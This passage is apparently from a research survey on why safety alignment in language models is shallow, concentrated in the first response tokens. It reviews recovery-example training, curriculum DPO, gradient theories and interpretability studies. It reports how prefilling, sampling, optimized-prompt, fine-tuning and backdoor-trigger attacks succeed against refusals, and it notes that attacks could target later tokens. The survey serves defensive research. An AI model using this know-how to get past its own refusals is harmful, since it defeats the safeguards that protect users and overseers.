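Qi and colleagues tested the causal claim more directly by making a model's alignment deeper. They used safety recovery examples, each built from a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The training text contains the request, the first k tokens of the harmful answer and then the refusal, often starting in the middle of a sentence. The model learns to produce the refusal from that point. The full objective is to minimize

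α × E[−ln π(r | x, h₁…hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−ln π(y′ | x′)],

where π is the model's probability and E is an average over examples. The second term covers ordinary instructions x′, paired with the original model's own responses y′, so that the model's everyday behaviour changes as little as possible. The researchers set α to 0.2. In half of the safety examples k was 0, which makes an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100.

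They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 256 harmful requests, none of which appeared in the tests.

| Attack | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Prefilling, 160 tokens | 47.9% | 6.7% |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Optimized prompts, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
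| Optimized prompts, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Requests presented as programming tasks | 82.5% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuning on harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The effect on usefulness was small. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming changed by at most 1.3 points, and some rose. None of these tests is designed to measure whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which training on extra refusals might cause.

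The prefilling results are the strongest but also the least surprising, because the training examples have the same form as the attack. The model did not simply memorize them, however. A different model wrote the harmful answers in the test, and the longest prefilled openings went 60 tokens beyond anything in training. How far the protection reached depended heavily on the training examples, as Qi and colleagues found when they varied the greatest length of the harmful beginnings:

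| Longest harmful beginning in training | 5 tokens prefilled | 40 tokens prefilled | 160 tokens prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 42.1% | 57.0% | 47.9% |
| 5 tokens | 3.0% | 41.8% | 40.0% |
| 25 tokens | 0.9% | 15.2% | 22.7% |
| 100 tokens | 2.8% | 4.5% | 6.7% |

A model trained to recover only from harmful openings of up to five tokens was still easy to attack with a 40-token opening. When training covered openings of up to 25 tokens, some of the ability to recover carried over to much longer ones, but far from all of it.

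This comparison also controls for the number of refusals, because the retrained models in the table all learned from the same refusals in the same proportions and differed only in where the refusals began. Depth therefore accounts for most of the difference in the prefilling results at 40 tokens and beyond.

The team tested the control variants only on prefilling and AlpacaEval, so additional refusal training could account for some of the gains against varied sampling and optimized prompts. Even if depth accounts for all of the improvement, optimized prompts on HEx-PHI still succeeded half as often as before. The search for these prompts also targeted only the opening of the response, and an attacker who knew about the defence could target later tokens. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks might defeat the defence.

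Fine-tuning on harmless data did much less damage to the retrained model than to the original. After training on the conversation summaries, 2.1 percent of the retrained model's responses were harmful, compared with 23.4 percent of the original's. But fine-tuning on harmful examples still raised the retrained model's rate to 55.2 percent, and the hidden trigger still worked 80.0 percent of the time.

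Meta had not released the data and training process behind Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the researchers trained an already aligned model on recovery examples, and they describe their implementation as sub-optimal for this reason. A short period of training can evidently extend existing refusals deeper into a response, but the experiment did not test whether the same examples would work as well if used in alignment from the beginning.

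### Deeper suppression without recovery examples

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* starts with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B whose safeguards others had removed. The study trains them using DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, with no examples of responses that begin harmfully and then refuse. It ranks the pairs by difficulty, counting a pair as easy if the model's own response is already closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. Training then goes through three stages, from easy pairs to hard ones, with harder pairs added gradually within each stage.

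DPO measures a model's progress against a reference model, normally a fixed copy of the starting model. Here, the model produced by each stage becomes the reference for the next, which lets later stages move further from the original. The baseline was ordinary DPO on the same data in random order.

With the curriculum, mean suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the baseline. In natural logarithms, 9.0 would make a typical token about 8,000 times less likely than in the unaligned model. Prefilling attacks also succeeded less often:

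| Model | No safeguards | Ordinary DPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

Optimized prompts, which the researchers developed on other versions of the models and then transferred, also became less effective. On Qwen3-8B, for example, their success rate fell from 31.6 to 13.4 percent. Scores on two general tests changed by at most about 3 points, and the models almost never refused harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones.

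Suppression became stronger almost everywhere in the response, including at the opening, although the study presents these results as deeper alignment. Total suppression roughly tripled, while suppression at positions 20 to 100 rose by a factor of 2.7, so the balance between early and late tokens changed little. Harmful responses to plain requests also fell, from 23.5 to 9.9 percent on average across three benchmarks. Better resistance to prefilling may reflect stronger safety training in general as much as a change in which part of the response it affects.

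Between 15 and 29 percent of prefilling attacks still worked despite this strong suppression. One likely reason is that the suppression was measured on the exact wording of particular unsafe answers. A model can become thousands of times less likely to produce that wording and still give the same information in other words. Recovery examples instead train the model to switch to a refusal. They brought the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat below 7 percent at every length tested, but this can't be compared directly with the 15 to 29 percent because the models and tests were different.

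## Why training might stop at the first tokens, and whether position is what matters

Qi and colleagues explain shallow alignment informally, in terms of the texts that appear in training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers, and people don't write half of a dangerous answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the scoring model grades only the language model's own responses. Once the language model has learned to refuse from the first word, it almost never begins a harmful answer, so it is almost never penalized for continuing one. Under either method, the model can do well by refusing at the start, and it gets little or no practice at stopping in the middle of a harmful answer.

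Later papers have expressed this argument mathematically. Young works out which tokens affect the harm score, and Lyu and colleagues work out which ones the base model still has to learn.

### Which tokens decide the harm

Young analyses training that minimizes

λ × E[Harm(y)] + KL(P‖P_base),

where y is a response drawn from the model P, Harm(y) is a score from 0 to 1 for the whole response, and λ sets the weight on avoiding harm. Let hₜ be the expected harm given the first t tokens, which is the average score over all the ways the model might continue. Each new token can move this expectation up or down. The harm information at position t is the average squared size of the move:

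Iₜ = E[(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)²].

The values of Iₜ add up to the variance of the harm score, so each value measures how much of the uncertainty about harm its token resolves. The harm horizon is the earliest position after which Iₜ is always zero, which means the tokens up to that position determine the score.

Suppose a model's first token is a refusal with probability 0.9, and any other first token makes harm certain. Expected harm is 0.1 before the first token, and afterward it is 0 if the token is a refusal and 1 if it isn't. The harm information at token 1 is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. This is the entire variance in harm, so the harm horizon is 1.

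Now suppose the second token corrects half of the harmful openings. Expected harm starts at 0.05, and the first token moves it to 0 if it opens a refusal or 0.5 if it opens a harmful response. After a harmful opening, the second token moves it to either 0 or 1.

| Case | Harm information at token 1 | Harm information at token 2 | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
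| Half of harmful openings corrected | 0.0225 | 0.025 | 0.0475 |

The link to training is a formula for the gradient of expected harm:

∇E[Harm] = Σ E[Cov(hₜ, ∇ ln P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁))],

where the sum runs over positions and the covariance is over the possible next tokens. If every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and that position contributes nothing. This is the case everywhere past the horizon.

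The exact result is less useful than it looks, because it gives a zero gradient only where a late refusal wouldn't change the harm score. If a late refusal would lower the score, the earlier tokens haven't settled it, so the horizon must lie further on. Deeper alignment past the horizon therefore wouldn't reduce harm as the theory measures it.

Young's more general result avoids this problem. It limits the squared size of the gradient at each position to Iₜ times a constant. Suppose a model opens harmfully once in 1,000 responses and its second token corrects 1 percent of those openings. The second token then carries about 1 percent as much harm information as the first, so the limit on its gradient, which scales with the square root of that information, is about a tenth as large. Both signals are tiny because harmful openings are rare. This is close to Qi and colleagues' informal account,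 except that the signal for correcting a harmful opening is weak rather than missing.

The theory treats the harm score as fixed and known, and considers one prompt and one response at a time. Young also shows that KL divergence from the base model should follow harm information, but only when λ is small. The simplest version of that proof gives each position its own parameters, but a real model uses the same parameters at every position. With shared parameters, changes made for early tokens also affect later ones, so late in a harmful answer an aligned model might differ from its base model but should be no better at recovering. Young reports no experiments that test this prediction.

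In practice, the score comes from a model trained on people's preferences, and the early tokens may largely determine that score even when the harm comes later. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Xuan Qi, Jiahao Qiu and colleagues (2025) truncated the responses in preference datasets and trained scoring models and DPO models on what remained. Models trained on the first half of each response or less did about as well as models trained on full responses, and sometimes better. On one dataset, a scoring model did better with only the first 40 percent. However, these datasets recorded general preferences, and 40 percent of a 300-token response is 120 tokens, which is far longer than a refusal prefix.

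As a remedy, Young adds a penalty whenever the model fails to turn back from harmful text. Past the horizon, the best solution to the new objective raises the log-odds of a recovery token by a fixed amount. An increase of 4.6 raises a probability of 1 percent to about 50 percent, but a probability of one in a million needs an increase of 13.8 to reach 50 percent. This result gives a mathematical reason for using safety recovery examples, and it suggests that recovery will be harder to teach where the base model almost never turns back.

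### Tokens the base model can already predict

Lyu and colleagues argue that safety training has little to change after the opening because the base model can already continue a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push on an opening refusal token with a probability of 0.01 is therefore 99 times as strong as the push on a later token with a probability of 0.99.

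Their theorem assumes that, beyond some position, the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε, for an arbitrarily small ε. Under that assumption, supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the later next-token distributions close to the base model's. But the probabilities they measured were only around 0.5, where the push on a token is half its maximum strength.

The proof depends on how much the model's probabilities can respond to changes in its token scores. It limits the squared size of that response to 2ε. When the model is 99 percent certain, the limit is 0.02. When it is 50 percent certain, the limit is 1, which has no effect because the quantity is always below 0.5. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a weaker version of the assumption. The theorem also requires a smaller learning rate for longer training, which alone restricts how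 much the model's predictions for later tokens can change.

An average of 0.5 could also come from a mixture of nearly certain tokens and very uncertain ones. If so, by the same reasoning, training should change the uncertain tokens wherever they occur. The opening would stand out mainly because it is so uncertain there whether the base model will refuse.

Better evidence supports the idea that models simply continue what they have begun. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) studied a small model that had no safety training and whose responses began with a compliant phrase. Blocking the early response tokens from attending to that phrase cut the share of harmful continuations from 64 to 25 percent, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left it at 64 percent. A compliant opening therefore has a strong effect even when there is no safety training to overcome.

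The two theories make different predictions about some tokens. Late in a refusal, a model may assign similar probabilities to two polite phrases, and the choice between them doesn't affect harm. Under Young's analysis, reinforcement learning would not change that choice to reduce harm, while under Lyu and colleagues' account, supervised fine-tuning would still change it. The Qwen Pilot Team found a similar contrast between the two methods, but on mathematics problems.

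Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, propose a more general cause. They argue that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every later prediction, while signals for later tokens weaken as they pass through longer chains of context. Their plot for Llama 3.1 8B shows KL divergence falling from about 1.8 to 0.5 over the first 20 tokens, but this is the pattern the theory has to explain, and the plot doesn't measure the training signal. A weakness built into the token-by-token loss should also affect pretraining, which uses the same loss and teaches models to predict later tokens very well.

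### Whether preference training can reach later tokens

Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimize them. Yet the curriculum study found that, after training with DPO, unsafe tokens were suppressed much more strongly well into harmful answers. Young says the analysis covers DPO, but derives the gradient only for expected harm, averaged over the model's own responses.

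DPO instead uses fixed pairs of responses. Write y⁺ for the safe response in a pair and y⁻ for the harmful one. A training step moves the parameters in the direction

w × [∇ ln π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ ln π(y⁻ | x)],

where π is the model's probability, x is the request, and the weight w is larger when the model does not yet favour the safe response strongly enough. The log-probability of the harmful response is a sum over its tokens, so every token in it contributes a term with the same weight. The 80th token of a harmful answer gets a push downwards even if the first token had already settled the harm, and even if the model would never have written that answer. The zero-gradient theorem therefore does not cover DPO as developers use it.

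Young's conclusion does hold for an idealized form of DPO. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, and with perfect preference data and no limits on the model the two have the same best solution. In Young's notation, that solution is

P*(y) ∝ P_base(y) × exp(−λ × Harm(y)).

If the first k tokens determine Harm(y), the exponential factor is the same for every continuation, so it cancels out of the later next-token distributions and leaves them exactly as they were in the base model. Perfectly optimized DPO would therefore be shallow. Actual DPO can suppress later tokens because, with limited data and training time, it doesn't reach this optimum.

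The results in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* are hard to reconcile with a strict version of either theory. Even ordinary DPO cut the success rate of prefilling attacks by 29 to 48 percentage points from its level before training. Young's account predicts no improvement in recovery if the prefilled harmful openings extended past the horizon. Ordinary DPO also made unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 far less likely, but Lyu and colleagues' theorem, which does cover DPO, implies that later distributions should barely change.

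The models had once had safeguards, so DPO may have partly revived an ability to turn back that a true base model would lack. Young's analysis also keeps the base model fixed, whereas the curriculum replaces its reference model after each stage. The curriculum's extra depth is therefore not a clean test of the theory, but the gains from ordinary DPO show that preference training need not stop at the opening.

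### Order, position and decisions

In an ordinary language model, the first token is also the first one written, so experiments on it can't separate the effect of position from the effect of order. Diffusion language models can separate them because they start with a response made entirely of blanks and fill it in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) fixed a refusal or a compliant phrase at different places in the blank response before the model filled in the rest. Refusals made the base versions of two diffusion models much safer at every position tested, and compliant phrases made the aligned versions much less safe. The effects were stronger near the start of the response, so both the text fixed first and its position seem to matter.

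Even in ordinary models, the important stretch can be longer than one token. Kwon found an internal signal in Qwen2.5-1.5B that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then strengthened it at different points in responses that had begun by complying. Strengthening it in the first half of a stretch of roughly 20 tokens restored refusals in 42 percent of cases, about the same as strengthening it throughout. The rate was only 9 percent when the signal was strengthened at the very start alone, and 6 percent when it was strengthened in the second half, even at double strength. Random signals of the same size restored refusals in about 14 percent of cases, so part of the effect was general disruption. The result still supports an early window, though it comes from a very small model.

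A model can also learn to make its safety decision later. In *ShallowDefend*, the model assesses the request before stating its decision to comply or refuse. When the researchers removed the decision step and trained the model in the same way, safety fell on every test, and against attacks written by people it fell below that of the original model. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less.

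The researchers also replaced the model's decision with one of their own. Forcing a decision to refuse made even models without the new training completely safe, much as a refusal prefix does for a base model. Forcing a decision to comply made the models without the new training much less safe, but the trained models still gave mostly safe replies. The training had therefore changed how the models wrote the reply as well as how they made the decision.

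These interventions are better evidence than the study's KL curve, which peaks near where the decision usually falls in the trained model's own responses. To draw the curve, the researchers had every model read a response from the original model. That response contained no assessment or decision, so the models were not reading a decision at the peak.

Lyu and colleagues and *ShallowDefend* both find that a response can turn harmful after a refusal has begun, which is a further problem for accounts based only on the opening. The finding also undermines an assumption that Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025) make in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, that a model never leaves a refusal once it has stated one. They model generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, where each state is the text so far. They define safety depth as the position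 at which the model refuses, and calculate how much fine-tuning would make it almost certain to stay in that refusal. Their formula also needs rescaling to give valid probabilities, because in their worked example 65 training steps would otherwise raise the probability of staying in a refusal to about 1.5. The calculation shows how refusals could become stable under these assumptions, but not how deep a real model's alignment is.

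Models also carry information about harm long after the opening. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, took the markers that normally signal the start of the assistant's turn and inserted them partway through responses. A simple classifier could tell harmful responses from harmless ones with more than 99.5 percent accuracy using the model's internal state at these markers. It was consistently less accurate when it used the state at the last ordinary token.

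The markers changed behaviour as well. After 100 tokens of a harmful answer, Claude Sonnet 4 refused to continue less than 25 percent of the time. With the markers inserted, it refused more than 95 percent of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because training tied the model's safety knowledge to the start of the assistant's turn. That fits the shallow account well, because the markers turn a point deep in the response into something like a new opening.

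The classifier's accuracy is weaker evidence about safety training, because by the middle of a harmful answer the context already contains harmful text, which a model could recognize using what it learned in pretraining. A DeepSeek model often failed to refuse when the researchers inserted the markers, yet the classifier still detected harm in its internal state almost every time, so recognizing harm and acting on it are evidently separate abilities. Running the same classifier on base models would help show how much of the signal comes from safety training.

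These findings count against the idea that the first five tokens are special in themselves, but none of them shows that ordinary safety training protects every part of a response equally. They are compatible with a broader version of the shallow account, in which safety training acts mainly where a response's direction is decided. That point is the opening in a plain refusal, and the stated decision when a model is trained to assess requests first. Lyu and colleagues go further, arguing that depth is an incomplete goal because a model needs to be able to recover from harmful text wherever it appears.

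The wider claim is also harder to test, because almost any peak in divergence could be called a decision point after the fact. Young's harm information could identify decision points in advance. Researchers could stop a response at each position, have the model finish it many times and grade the results for harm. If the wider claim is right, the trained model should differ most from the base model at the positions where expected harm changes most, even if they come late in the response.
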